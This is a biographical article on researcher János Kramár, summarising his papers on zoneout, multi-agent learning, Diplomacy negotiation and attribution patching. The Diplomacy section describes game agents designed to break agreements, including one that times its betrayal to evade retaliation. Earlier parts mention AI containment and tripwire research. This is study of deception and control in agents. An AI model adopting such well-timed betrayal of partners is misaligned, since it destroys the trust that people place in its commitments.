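# János Kramár: from recurrent networks in Montreal to safety research at Google DeepMind

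## Education, the Future of Life Institute and Zoneout

János Kramár is a machine-learning researcher at Google DeepMind who works on AI safety. Most of his recent papers are about how to explain what a language model computes internally or how people can supervise models whose work they cannot easily check.

The first paper listed under Kramár's name in dblp, a computer science bibliography, is on computational linguistics and dates from 2010. In 2016 and 2017 he published two papers on confining AI systems and one, written in Montreal, on training recurrent neural networks. A robotics paper followed in February 2018, then several years of work on games and groups of artificial agents. Since 2023 his papers have mainly been about interpretability and the oversight of language models.

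### Mathematics in Toronto, statistics at Harvard

In 2003, as a pupil at University of Toronto Schools, Kramár won the Canadian Mathematical Olympiad, a three-hour paper of five problems. 85 invited students took part, according to the Canadian Mathematical Society's *35th Canadian Mathematical Olympiad Winners* (2003). That July he competed for Canada at the International Mathematical Olympiad in Tokyo, where he was the only one of the team's six members not to win a medal, according to the society's *Canada Wins Two Gold and Three Bronze Medals* (2003). He won a bronze the next year, placing 143rd with 22 points out of 42, according to the International Mathematical Olympiad's *Team Score Distribution* for 2004. The Future of Life Institute, for which he later volunteered, also lists a gold medal in the 2004 Canadian Computing Competition in its online biography, *Janos Kramar*.

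He then studied at the University of Toronto and competed for it in the Putnam, the annual mathematics contest for undergraduates in the United States and Canada. According to the institute's biography, he placed in the top 30 in 2007 and 2008. The official results fit this only if those are the years in which the organisers announced them. In the December 2007 contest, which 3,753 students entered, he was among the eight students ranked 17th to 24th, according to the William Lowell Putnam Mathematical Competition's *Announcement of winners of the sixty-eighth competition held on December 1, 2007*. A year earlier he received an honourable mention, and the Toronto team he was on came fourth. Honourable mentions in that contest ran from 27th to 78th place, according to Barbeau (2007), *Putnam results in Canada*. The competition's announcement for December 2008 does not include his name.

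One of his Putnam teammates, Viktoriya Krakovna, also co-wrote his first listed paper, *A Generalized-Zero-Preserving Method for Compact Encoding of Concept Lattices* (Skala, Krakovna and colleagues, 2010). Parsers are programs that work out the grammatical structure of sentences, and the paper deals with parsers that keep a hierarchy of concepts and must constantly combine two of them, an operation called "join". It looks for ways to encode each concept as a short string of bits so that a computer can do the joins fast.

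In the same year Kramár was a visiting fellow at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of AI more capable than people. In a short conference paper from that time, *How Intelligible is Intelligence?*, Salamon, Rayhawk and Kramár (2010) asked whether efficient algorithms for general intelligence follow from a few simple principles, as in physics, or have to be a collection of special-case solutions. They thought that if the principles are simple, human-level AI should arrive through a conceptual breakthrough, with little warning, and its abilities may then grow rather suddenly past the human level. But people might also be able to understand such a design well enough to make it demonstrably safe. If there are no simple principles, progress should be gradual and rely on black-box technology too complicated for proofs or advance control.

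They acknowledged that their evidence was mixed. Some learning algorithms that fit into 100 lines of Python will, in the limit, predict any data source at least as well as any other computable predictor, but they need infinite computing power. The "no free lunch" theorems of machine learning count against simple principles, since they show that no learner is better than another across all possible worlds, only better suited to the regularities of a particular one. From biology they cited the correlation between brain size and intelligence, which suggests that evolution could get more intelligence by adding more of the same tissue, and the separate evolution of complex learning in cephalopods, crows, parrots, elephants and primates. They thought that the evidence on balance "weakly" favoured simple principles and therefore a relatively abrupt takeoff, but described it as extremely preliminary.

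The neural networks Kramár has worked on since then fit neither side of this division well. Their training procedures are short and general, as the first view predicts, but the trained networks are black boxes, as on the second view. Much of his later research tries to work out what happens inside them.

The 2010 paper lists his affiliation as Harvard. According to the institute's biography, he has a master's degree in statistics from there and organised the Boston MIRIx workshops, local meetings on MIRI's research problems.

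### The Future of Life Institute

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a non-profit organisation concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, especially AI. FLI lists Kramár on its *Past Volunteers* page. His most substantive recorded contribution is to *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, a research agenda that FLI intended as a source of suggestions for researchers seeking grants.

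The survey's topics range from unemployment and the law of self-driving cars to forecasts of AI progress. Its core divides technical safety work into four parts: verification, validity, security and control. Verification concerns whether the builders made the system correctly by its own specification, and validity concerns whether a system that meets its specification still has unwanted effects. Security means keeping out people who would manipulate the system, while control concerns whether humans can still correct it once it is running. The long-term topics are more speculative and include software and hardware containment, tripwires, and methods to detect an intent to deceive. The introduction includes thanks to Kramár, Jim Babcock, Steve Greidinger, Richard Mallah and Max Tegmark for lists of additional research projects and directions. It does not state who suggested what, so nobody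 can trace a particular item in the survey to Kramár.

The author archive on the Future of Life Institute's website also lists 34 posts, one open letter and one resource under his name, including the lists of signatories to the institute's open letter on AI and to its later set of principles. The bylines are evidence that he posted these pages, but not that he wrote the text.

Kramár wrote two papers with James Babcock and Roman Yampolskiy on how to keep a possibly dangerous AI system confined: *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016) and *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017).

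### How recurrent networks learn

By 2016 Kramár was in Montreal, and the work he did there needs some background. A neural network consists of many simple units in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed curve, for instance tanh, which squeezes any number into the range between −1 and 1. The number that results is the unit's activation for that input. (The word also covers the vector of all such numbers in a layer.)

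Training the network requires a loss, a number that measures how far the output is from the right answer. The gradient of the loss with respect to a weight is the rate at which the loss changes as that weight changes. Training computes this gradient for every weight, shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times. One can also take the gradient with respect to an activation, which shows how much the final result depends on a given unit's output.

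A recurrent neural network (RNN) reads a sequence step by step, a character or a word at a time, and carries a vector of activations, the hidden state, from each step to the next. In the simplest kind the new hidden state is

hₜ = tanh(W · xₜ + U · hₜ₋₁ + b)

where xₜ is the input at step t, hₜ₋₁ the previous hidden state, W and U tables of weights and b a constant vector. The same weights serve at every step. The hidden state is all the memory the network has, so anything from the start of a sentence that matters at its end must survive in it.

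Training calculates how an early hidden state affected a late error by working backwards through the sequence, multiplying by one factor for each step. Salehinejad, Sankar and colleagues (2018) explain why this goes wrong in *Recent Advances in Recurrent Neural Networks*. If every factor is at most some number δ below 1, the signal from k steps back shrinks at least as fast as δ to the power k. With δ at 0.5, less than a thousandth is left after ten steps. The network then gets almost no information on how to change its handling of distant inputs, so it does not learn to use them. This is called the vanishing gradient problem.

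The usual remedy at the time was the long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which dates from 1997. It splits the state into a memory cell c, which holds information for long periods, and a hidden state h, which is a transient working copy. At each step, the network computes "gates", numbers between 0 and 1 that control the flow of information. The forget gate f sets how much of the old cell remains, the input gate i sets how much new material g enters, and the output gate o sets how much of the cell appears in the hidden state.

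### Zoneout

Networks with many weights tend to fit their training examples too closely and do worse on new ones. Methods for reducing this problem are called regularisation. The best known, dropout, sets randomly chosen activations to zero during training so that the network does not rely too heavily on any one unit. In an RNN, this can erase information the network needs to remember, because the hidden state is its memory. If a unit has a 25% chance of being set to zero at each step, it has only about a 6% chance of getting through ten steps intact. The first successful users of dropout in RNNs applied it only to the connections between layers, not to those through time.

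*Zoneout* (Krueger, Maharaj and colleagues, 2016) proposed a small change in which a randomly chosen unit keeps its value from the previous step. David Krueger and Tegan Maharaj contributed equally as lead authors, but there is no other note of who did what. Kramár was the third of ten authors and was affiliated with École Polytechnique de Montréal. The group presented the paper at the International Conference on Learning Representations in Toulon in April 2017. Mila, the Montreal AI institute, lists him among its alumni with this one publication in its directory entry *János Kramár*.

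Let uₜ be the candidate value, the one that a unit would take at step t in an ordinary RNN. Let dₜ be a random mask, which is 1 with probability z and 0 otherwise, drawn separately for each unit and step. Then the two methods are

Zoneout: hₜ = dₜ · hₜ₋₁ + (1 − dₜ) · uₜ

Dropout: hₜ = dₜ · 0 + (1 − dₜ) · uₜ

Suppose a unit had the value 0.8 at the last step, its candidate is now 0.2, and z is 0.25. In training, zoneout leaves the unit at 0.8 a quarter of the time and moves it to 0.2 otherwise. After training, the network always uses the average, 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.35. Dropout at the same rate gives 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.15, which depends on the old value only through the candidate.

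For an LSTM the authors applied the idea to the cell and the hidden state with separate masks, here dₜ and eₜ:

cₜ = dₜ · cₜ₋₁ + (1 − dₜ) · (fₜ · cₜ₋₁ + iₜ · gₜ)

hₜ = eₜ · hₜ₋₁ + (1 − eₜ) · (oₜ · tanh(fₜ · cₜ₋₁ + iₜ · gₜ))

The second equation uses the newly computed cell content even when the first keeps the old content. A unit whose cell has zoned out can therefore still react to new input through its hidden state. On one task, the best rates were 0.5 for cells and 0.05 for hidden states, so both freeze together only 2.5% of the time. Krueger and colleagues suspected that the high rate works for cells because a forget gate close to 1 has nearly the same effect.

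The most similar method was recurrent dropout, which Stanislau Semeniuta and colleagues had published earlier in 2016. It randomly drops new updates to a memory cell but lets the forget gate act as usual. When an update is dropped, a cell at 0.8 with a forget gate of 0.9 falls to 0.72, whereas zoneout would hold it at 0.8. Stochastic depth, another related method, skips whole layers at random. In an RNN, that would mean ignoring the entire input at some steps, whereas zoneout freezes some units and lets the rest take in the input.

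#### Why keeping a value might help

When a unit keeps its value, a small change in the old value produces an equal change in the new one, so the factor for that step is 1 and the training signal passes back undiminished. When dropout zeroes the unit, the factor is 0 and the signal stops. For a single unit whose ordinary factor is 0.5, with z at 0.25, the average factor per step is 0.625 with zoneout and 0.375 with dropout. Over ten steps, about 0.9% of the signal survives with zoneout, 0.1% with neither method and 0.005% with dropout. Real networks have many interacting units, but the direction of the effect should be the same.

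Kramár and his co-authors tested this on permuted MNIST, a task in which the network receives images of handwritten digits one pixel at a time in a fixed scrambled order. After one pass through the training data, they measured the average size of the gradient with respect to the memory cells at each step. A larger share of the gradient reached the early steps with zoneout than with an unregularised LSTM, and the share was smallest with dropout. Each share is relative to that network's own total, and the measurements come from one task early in training, so they support the mechanism but don't show that it accounts for better results.

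A further experiment, suggested by a reviewer, makes it doubtful that gradient flow is the main cause. The researchers drew one set of masks at the start and used it for every training example, which kept the same kind of shortcuts through time but removed the changing noise. The network did worse than a plain LSTM on both training and validation data. The noise is evidently essential, and the shortcuts may mainly keep it from doing too much harm in a network that has to remember things.

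#### Results

Three of the tests were in language modelling, where the network predicts the next character or word. The Penn Treebank is a corpus of a million words, and Text8 is cleaned-up text from Wikipedia. Bits per character measures how much more information is needed, on average, to identify the next character given the network's prediction. Perplexity is the corresponding measure for words, roughly the number of equally likely words the network is choosing between. Lower scores are better on both measures.

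| Test set | Plain LSTM | Recurrent dropout | Zoneout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank, characters (bits per character) | 1.356 | 1.286 | 1.252 |
| Penn Treebank, words (perplexity) | 114.5 | 87.0 | 77.4 |
| Text8, characters (bits per character) | 1.408 | 1.401 | 1.336 |
| Permuted MNIST (error rate) | 10.2% | 7.5% | 6.9% |

The character-level results are the clearest. Zoneout beat every other regulariser that Kramár and his co-authors ran themselves, and did so by a large margin on Text8, where recurrent dropout hardly helped. (The paper's text gives 1.27 for the best Penn Treebank model and its table gives 1.252, but zoneout leads with either figure.) Zoneout also improved two other kinds of recurrent network, taking the gated recurrent unit from 1.53 to 1.41 bits and the simple tanh network from 1.67 to 1.52. More elaborate models were still slightly ahead. A three-layer hierarchical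 LSTM had reached 1.24 on the Penn Treebank and 1.29 on Text8.

On the word-level task, zoneout alone was not competitive. Adding it to a network that already had ordinary dropout between its layers improved the score by only one point, from 78.4 to 77.4. Yarin Gal's variational dropout, which keeps the same mask for all the steps of a sequence, had already reached 73.4.

On the scrambled digits, recurrent batch normalisation alone did better than zoneout alone, with an error of 4.6%. This method rescales activations to a standard range as the network runs. As in the word-level test, zoneout was useful as an addition to other methods, and combining the two lowered the error to 4.1%, the best published result at the time.

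The tables report the best setting for each method but not the spread over repeated runs, so readers cannot tell whether small differences, such as a perplexity gain of one point or an error reduction of half a percentage point, would hold up with a different random start. Kramár and his co-authors took the general network settings from earlier work instead of tuning them for zoneout, which makes the results more credible, although they did try a range of zoneout probabilities.

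Kamil Rocki, Tomasz Kornuta and Maharaj soon built on zoneout by making the probability of zoning out depend on how surprising the last input had been, and set a record on another Wikipedia corpus in 2016. The transformer, which researchers at Google introduced in 2017, lets each position in a text draw directly on all the earlier ones. It carries no hidden state from step to step, so a unit has no previous value to keep. When transformers displaced RNNs in language modelling, zoneout fell out of use there too.

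## Multi-agent research at DeepMind and the game of Diplomacy

After Montreal, Kramár joined the London AI laboratory that is now Google DeepMind, by February 2018 at the latest, when his first paper from there appeared. *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning for Diverse Visuomotor Skills* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2018) describes training a simulated robot arm on six tasks, such as stacking blocks and pouring. The team used reinforcement learning, in which a program (the "agent") learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The agent also earned reward for behaving like a human operator, whom the team had recorded 30 times per task. On a real arm, the trained agent lifted a block in 16 of 25 attempts and stacked one block on another in 7 of 20.

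Over the next four years he worked mostly on groups of agents. Tacchetti, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Relational Forward Models for Multi-Agent Learning*, trained networks to predict what each agent in a group would do next. The size of the internal signal from one agent or object to another agent indicated how strongly the first influenced the second. Kramár is credited on the 2019 conference version but not on the first preprint. Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*, trained a selfish agent alongside "imitators", which earned extra reward for treating others as well or as badly as the selfish agent did. The selfish agent learned to cooperate, but went back to free-riding when training continued without the imitators. *OpenSpiel* (Lanctot, Lockhart and colleagues, 2019), which has 27 authors including Kramár, introduced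 a public library of more than 20 games and the algorithms to play them. Gemp, with Kramár and seven others (2021), in *Sample-based Approximation of Nash in Large Many-Player Games via Gradient Descent*, approximated Nash equilibria, which are sets of strategies from which no player gains by switching alone. The largest games had seven players with 21 actions each, which makes nearly two billion combinations.

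Kramár's first paper as lead author at DeepMind, *Should I tear down this wall?* (2020), was about how a planner could choose a change to an environment without trying it out. Kramár, Rabinowitz and colleagues recorded about 200,000 rounds of each of two games in which five agents gather apples. They trained a network on these recordings to predict, at any moment of play, how much more reward each agent would collect. To judge a change such as removing a wall, they edited the current state of the game to include it, ran the network on the result and combined the predictions into a measure of the group's total reward or its inequality.

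On average, the changes chosen this way were 56% as effective as those of a benchmark that tested every option four times in the real simulator. Results were good for removed walls, but with added walls, the best network raised the group's reward by only 13 points, compared with 71 for the benchmark. Free-standing walls never occurred in the recordings, so the network had to extrapolate. Kramár and colleagues acknowledged that the method also cannot predict how agents that keep learning would adapt to the planner.

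### Diplomacy without negotiation

Diplomacy is a board game for seven players, set on a map of Europe. Thirty-four of the provinces are supply centres. Owning more of them lets a player build more armies and fleets, and a player who owns a majority wins. All units are equally strong, so a player usually needs two units to take a contested province, one to move in and one to support it. The supporting unit may belong to another player.

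In Diplomacy, players negotiate, then write their orders in secret and reveal them all at once. The rules don't bind them to their promises. If France orders a unit from Paris to Burgundy and Germany orders one there from Munich, neither gets in. If the French unit in Marseilles supports the move, France wins by two to one, unless Italy cuts the support by attacking Marseilles from Piedmont. Because each player commands many units, there are between 10²¹ and 10⁶⁴ legal combinations of orders per turn, compared with fewer than 100 legal moves for a chess player.

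Anthony, Eccles and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration*, began with the version that forbids negotiation, known as No-Press. The paper's contribution note names Kramár among those who designed the learning algorithm, the evaluation and the improvements to the network. The agent has a policy network, which gives the probability of each possible set of orders, and a value network, which estimates each player's chance of winning from a given position. Both started out by imitating a collection of about 150,000 human games. No computer can check 10²¹ options, so the agent chooses its orders by a shortcut called sampled best response:

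1. It draws a number of candidate sets of orders for itself from the policy network.
2. It draws several guesses at what the other six players will do.
3. It combines every candidate with every guess, works out the resulting position from the rules, and gets the value network's estimate of its chance of winning there.
4. It plays the candidate with the highest average.

The researchers had agents play many games in this way, trained the networks to predict the chosen orders and the final results, and repeated the cycle with the improved networks. An agent that learns only to beat its latest opponent can keep returning to the same strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors, so one variant drew the opponents' orders from randomly chosen earlier stages of training. The simpler variant without this precaution also kept improving, which surprised the researchers.

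The best earlier agent was DipNet, a network that Philip Paquette and colleagues had trained to imitate human play. One new agent playing against six copies of DipNet scored between 19% and 26%, depending on the variant, compared with an equal share of about 14%. One DipNet playing against six new agents scored at most 2.3%. But the strongest program designed to exploit the new agents' weaknesses won 48% of its games against six copies.

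Anthony and colleagues expected that later agents that could communicate might learn to mislead other players. They proposed using games like Diplomacy as a sandbox for studying manipulation before it matters elsewhere.

### Contracts

Kramár took up this idea as first author of *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy* (Kramár, Eccles and colleagues, 2022), published in *Nature Communications*. He and his colleagues gave the No-Press agents a way to make agreements, then studied what happens when some agents break them. In *AI for the board game Diplomacy*, a post published the same day, Bachrach and Kramár (2022) described the main question as which conditions promote trustworthy communication between agents.

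A contract in this work applies only to the next turn. It is a pair of restrictions, D = (Rᵢ, Rⱼ), where Rᵢ and Rⱼ are the sets of orders that players i and j may still give. For instance, Red might agree not to move from the Ruhr to Burgundy and to send its unit in Piedmont to Marseilles, and in return Green would move from Brest to Gascony.

The agents negotiated under one of two sets of rules. In the *Mutual Proposal* protocol, the only contract two players can make is a peace agreement. It forbids each player from moving into a province the other occupies, entering or holding a supply centre the other owns, or helping anyone else to do so. The agreement takes effect if both players propose it, and a player can be at peace with several others at once.

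In the *Propose-Choose* protocol, a contract specifies every order that both players will give. Each player can offer one contract to each of the other six. Each player then picks one of the contracts it has offered or received, and two players have a deal only if they pick the same one. An agent that asks for too much is likely to lose its partner to a better offer.

An agent estimates a contract's value by simulating the next turn with and without it. For a possible peace, it first samples orders for all seven players as if there were no deal, and averages the value network's estimates of its own chance of winning in the resulting positions. It then replaces only the sampled orders that would break the peace and averages again. If the second average is higher, it proposes the peace. Reusing the other orders makes the comparison more precise, because chance affects both averages in nearly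 the same way.

Propose-Choose is harder, because there are so many possible contracts. The agent samples candidate orders for itself and its partner, keeps those that look best for the two of them together, and evaluates every pairing. It then ranks the pairings by the Nash bargaining solution, a rule from game theory that selects the deal with the largest value of

(d₁ − d₁⁰) × (d₂ − d₂⁰)

where d₁ and d₂ are the two players' chances of winning under the deal, and d₁⁰ and d₂⁰ their chances without it. A deal that leaves either player worse off gets a score of zero.

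Suppose both players have a 0.14 chance of winning without a deal. One deal would raise their chances to 0.19 and 0.18, and another to 0.16 and 0.22. The first deal has a score of 0.05 × 0.04 = 0.0020 and the second 0.02 × 0.08 = 0.0016, so the first is chosen. The second deal has the larger total gain, 0.10 against 0.09, but it gives the first player little reason to accept.

It is hard to say what a player would get "without a deal", because a player who turns down one partner may reach a deal with another. If the second player in the example could get 0.17 from a deal with someone else, its gains from the two deals would shrink to 0.01 and 0.05. The second deal would then score higher, at 0.0010 against 0.0005 for the first. To account for this, the algorithm simulates the bargaining between all pairs of players. It finds the best deal for each pair, updates every player's fallback to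 what its best alternative partner would offer, and repeats.

In the first experiments, contracts were binding. Kramár and colleagues combined one to six negotiating agents with silent ones and ran 10,000 games with each mixture. Negotiators won up to 2.49 times as often as silent agents under Propose-Choose, and up to 1.56 times as often under Mutual Proposal. Both kinds of agent used the same networks and chose their orders by the same method, so the difference comes from the negotiation. The advantage grew with the number of negotiators because each had more potential partners. Mutual Proposal may have helped less partly because peace was the only contract it offered, and another type might have done better.

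### Broken contracts and sanctions

Since promises in Diplomacy are not binding, the next experiments let some agents break their contracts. The Simple Deviator makes contracts like any other negotiator and then chooses its orders as if it had made none. The Conditional Deviator assumes that its partner will keep the contract, and breaks it whenever its best order overall looks better than its best order under the contract. In games against negotiators that always kept their contracts, Conditional Deviators won two to three times as often. An agent that always keeps its contracts is therefore easy to exploit if it continues to deal with agents that break theirs.

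Kramár and colleagues tried two defences. Agents of the first type, Binary Negotiators, refuse all further contracts with a player who has broken one with them. This reduced the deviators' advantage a great deal but did not always remove it. The second type, Sanctioning Agents, also try to make the deviator lose. After player j breaks a contract with player i, player i chooses its orders to maximise

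Vᵢ − αVⱼ

where Vᵢ and Vⱼ are the estimated chances that i and j will win. With α at 0, the agent would ignore the betrayal, and with a very large α it would care only about the deviator's defeat. The experiments used α = 1. Suppose one set of orders leaves the agent with a 0.20 chance and the deviator with 0.15, while another leaves them with 0.18 and 0.08. The differences are 0.05 and 0.10, so a Sanctioning Agent chooses the second and gives up two percentage points of its own chance to take seven from the deviator.

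Conditional Deviators won much less often than Sanctioning Agents when the Sanctioning Agents outnumbered them. As long as nobody breaks a contract, Sanctioning Agents play exactly like ordinary negotiators, so they keep the full benefit of cooperation. Once a Sanctioning Agent starts retaliating, it continues until the end of the game. This makes it harsher than the imitators of 2019, which Eccles and colleagues designed to forgive.

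A deviator can therefore betray each Sanctioning Agent only once, and its best plan is to time the betrayal well. To see how much an agent could gain this way, the researchers built a Learned Deviator. It keeps its contracts until the immediate gain from breaking one is above a threshold while the danger of retaliation is below another. The danger counts as low if all its contract partners are weak, or if one partner is by far the strongest of the other players, since that partner has reason to oppose the agent anyway. From then on it acts as a Conditional Deviator. The researchers tried a grid of thresholds, with more than 40,000 games for each pair, in which one Learned Deviator played against six Sanctioning Agents. The results below are for the best thresholds they found.

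| | Mutual Proposal | Propose-Choose |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts kept | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| How much more often it won than a Sanctioning Agent | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| Average turn of the first break | 82 | 93 |
| Average length of games with a break | 101 turns | 110 turns |
| Wins in games with a break | 53.1% | 52.6% |

Winning 1.7% more often than the others is a tiny advantage, about 14.5% of games instead of 14.3%. Sanctions had removed nearly all the benefit of breaking contracts, which had previously doubled or tripled an agent's wins. However, the share of contracts kept is a poor measure of how far one could trust such an agent, because it can keep 99.8% of its contracts and still break the one that decides the game. It won more than half the games in which it broke a contract, though this must be partly because it waits for favourable positions before breaking one. Kramár and colleagues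 noted that human players also sometimes keep their promises until a crucial betrayal late in the game. They suggested that one reason may be that Diplomacy's designer made betrayal advantageous when the victim can no longer respond.

The search also covered only two thresholds, so a deviator with more freedom to learn might have found a better strategy. All the agents' policy and value networks stayed fixed after their original training, so the Sanctioning Agents could not learn to behave differently in these games.

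An agent that retaliates does worse itself, and its loss grows with the number of deviators. Agents that kept learning might find that they do better by leaving the punishment to others, or by breaking contracts themselves. In a supplementary analysis, the researchers found that a population of Sanctioning Agents is only close to an equilibrium, so individual agents could still gain a little by changing their behaviour. Cooperation could therefore decline over time. Bachrach and Kramár mentioned repeated games against the same opponents and systems of trust and reputation as possible remedies, but they had not tested either.

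The negotiation was very limited compared with the human game. Agents could only exchange contracts of a fixed form, between two players and for the next turn, and they had learned to play in games without communication. At about the same time, Bakhtin, Hu and colleagues (2022) presented Meta's Cicero, which combines a language model with planning and negotiates with people in ordinary language. According to Meta AI, Cicero scored more than twice its opponents' average over 40 games against 82 people.

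## Interpretability: attribution patching and sparse autoencoders

In 2023 Kramár moved from publishing on games to publishing on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network's behaviour by the computations inside it. *Tracr* (2023), on which he was second author, introduced a compiler that turns short, human-readable programs into the weights of a transformer. Researchers can test interpretability methods on these networks because, unlike with trained networks, they already know what the network computes.

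His other work that year gave several reasons why trained networks are hard to interpret. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied how Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters, answers multiple-choice questions. Existing tools could still find the few components that pass the correct letter to the output, but the researchers' explanation of what those components represent only partly held when they changed the answer labels. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that when one attention layer is disabled, another often compensates, so a component can look less important than it is.

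*Explaining Grokking Through Circuit Efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) examined why some networks memorise their training examples and only much later learn to handle new ones. The explanation was that two internal solutions compete, and the general one is slower to learn but needs smaller weights. Both get a perfect training score, so the score doesn't show which one a network is using. In the five *Fact Finding* posts of December 2023, Kramár and three colleagues traced how a language model recalls which sport an athlete plays. They narrowed the lookup to a few early layers but could not explain how the neurons there perform it.

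### Activation patching and its shortcut

A transformer splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer has attention heads, which carry information from earlier positions to later ones, and neurons, which work on each position separately. Researchers use activation patching to find out which of these components a behaviour depends on.

It needs two prompts, for instance one that pairs the city Barcelona with the country Spain and another that pairs Beijing with China. The researcher runs the model on the Barcelona prompt (the "clean" one) but replaces a single activation with its value from the Beijing prompt (the "noise"). The effect of component n is then

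I(n) = L(clean run with n at its noise value) − L(clean run)

where L is the loss, here the negative log probability of "Spain". A large effect means that the model relied on this component for its answer.

Every component needs its own run, and a neuron counts separately at each position in the text. A prompt of 1,024 tokens in Chinchilla therefore has 2.7 billion neuron nodes to test. In 2022 Neel Nanda, who later joined DeepMind, had described a shortcut called attribution patching, or AtP:

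estimated effect = (noise activation − clean activation) · gradient

AtP assumes that the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation stays constant as the activation changes to its noise value. It can then estimate the effects of all the components at once for a pair of prompts, using two forward passes to get the activations and one backward pass to get the gradients.

Kramár led the research for *AtP\** (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024), the first systematic study of the attribution patching (AtP) shortcut. He and his colleagues found two situations in which AtP badly underestimates important components, and they developed AtP\* to address both.

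#### Saturated attention

For each position, an attention head computes a query, which it compares with a key from every position it can draw on. The better a key matches, the larger its share of the head's attention, and the shares add up to 1. If only one key changes, its share follows a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that is almost flat at both ends:

σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

where x is the key's score relative to its competitors. Suppose a patch moves x from 8 to −2. The key's share falls from 0.9997 to 0.12, a change of −0.88. But at 8 the slope of the curve is only 0.000335, so the linear estimate is −10 × 0.000335, or about −0.003. AtP would treat a key that had lost most of its attention as irrelevant.

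The remedy, the query-key fix, calculates the new attention shares exactly and uses the gradient only for the rest of the network. Doing this directly for keys is slow because changing one key affects the shares at many positions. Kramár and colleagues sped it up by using the fact that changing one key doesn't alter the proportions among the other shares. The fix then takes less computation than two forward passes for all queries and keys together.

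#### Cancelling effects

A component can affect the output both directly and through later layers, and the two effects sometimes have opposite signs. Suppose the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, so the true total is 0.10. If attribution patching (AtP) overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, giving −0.99, the estimated total is only 0.01 and the component drops far down the ranking.

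The second repair, GradDrop, breaks up such cancellations. It recomputes the estimates once for each layer, setting the gradient through that layer's output to zero, and averages their absolute values. Suppose the network in the example has 24 layers and the whole indirect effect runs through one of them. Blocking that layer gives 1.00, blocking the component's own layer gives 0, and blocking each of the other 22 gives 0.01. The formula divides the sum, 1.22, by 23 instead of 24 to make up for the layer that gives 0. The result is about 0.05, five times the original estimate.

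Limited evidence suggests that cancellation causes these misses. Of the three neurons that GradDrop recovered most clearly, two had direct effects about 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between its indirect effects. GradDrop is also the part of AtP\* that takes the most compute, because it needs an extra backward pass for every layer.

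#### Verification and missed components

Kramár and colleagues used the estimates to decide which components to patch first. The researcher ranks the components by estimate, then works down the list and actually patches each one. An overestimate wastes one run, but the researcher may never reach a component whose estimate is far too low, so both repairs target underestimates.

To check for components they had missed, they patched many random sets of the remaining ones. For each component, they compared the average effect of the sets that included it with the average effect of the sets that did not. A statistical test then puts an upper limit on the effects of the remaining components, for instance by showing with 99% confidence that no component outside the top 1,024 has an effect larger than a certain size. This works only if the effects of components roughly add up when several are patched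 together.

The main comparison measured how many runs each method needed to find and verify the most important components in Pythia, a family of open language models, at sizes from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. AtP beat all the alternatives, which were patching components one by one in random order, patching random sets, and patching fixed blocks and then searching those with the largest effects. It was only somewhat less effective on two unrelated snippets of web text, which did not isolate a particular behaviour.

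The query-key fix brought most of the further improvement for attention. GradDrop found some important neurons that AtP had missed, but the extra computation it required upfront made it look worse on average. It also helped less over many prompt pairs, because a component whose effects cancel on one pair often has a detectable effect on another. Kramár and colleagues therefore recommended the full AtP\* for single pairs, AtP with the query-key fix for attention over many pairs, and plain AtP for neurons over many pairs.

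Kramár and his colleagues tested only a few sets of prompts and one family of models, and they compared rankings, not the sizes of the estimated effects. They judged AtP\* against activation patching, so it shares that method's weaknesses, including the Hydra effect, in which patching can understate a component's role because later layers make up for the change.

### A second-order correction

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, argued that most of AtP's error comes from the network downstream of the patched component. They split the error into

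½ δᵀHδ + remainder

where δ is the change in the activation and H, the Hessian, records how the gradient itself changes as the activation changes. With a single activation, the first term is just half the curvature times the squared change. This curvature depends on everything the signal passes through on its way to the output. In three model families it was 2 to 66 times as large as the curvature at the component itself, and the two were almost uncorrelated.

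Their correction adds this term to the AtP estimate and requires one more backward pass. For large changes, they divide the patch into several steps and correct each one. The table gives the average error on the five most important attention heads as a share of the range of true effects. In the names task, the model must identify who receives a drink in a sentence about two people.

| Model and task | AtP | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
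|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |

The 82% reduction in error that Zhang and Wang reported for large models is in the first row. On factual questions, the same correction to the same model removed only about 8% of the error. In Pythia-410M, the activations changed so much that a single step more than doubled the error.

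In the sigmoid example, the curve at x = 8 is flat and almost straight, so the one-step correction only moves the estimate from −0.003 to −0.020, while the true change is −0.88. Five steps give −0.95, which is close, but they take ten backward passes. For this failure, the query-key fix needs less compute and computes the change in attention exactly.

Zhang and Wang described AtP\* as a fix that uses only local curvature. This is a fair description of the query-key fix, which recalculates only the step after the patched query or key. It doesn't fit GradDrop, which blocks whole downstream layers and uses only ordinary gradients. Their main point still stands, because GradDrop doesn't measure downstream curvature either. It can reveal a component hidden by cancellation, but the value it gives is not a corrected estimate of the component's effect.

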